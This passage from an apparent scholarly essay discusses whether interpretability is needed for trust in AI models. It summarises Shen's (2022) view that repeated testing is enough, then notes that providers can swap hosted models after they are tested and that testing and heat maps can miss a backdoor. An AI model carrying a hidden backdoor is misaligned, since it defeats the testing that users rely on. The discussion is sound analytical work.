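The comparison worked because the researchers had chosen sex and race in advance. A list of successful audits also leaves out the faults that audits missed, and the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest there could be many.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For Shen, trusting a model means expecting it to do a specified job on specified data. To form that expectation, people need to be able to run the model as often as they like. Doctors trust ECG machines without knowing how they work, and patients learn to trust their pacemakers. Shen accepts that understanding a model's inner workings can reduce the number of tests needed and help when nobody has defined the job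 precisely. But people may have no good reason to trust the explanation itself, and a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong black box.

This argument works best for a fixed model with an honest supplier. Shen treats a model as a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but the provider of a hosted model can replace it after the customer has tested it. Testing can also miss a backdoor, and an ordinary heat map won't help find one, because it explains the model's answer to an input that somebody has thought to try.
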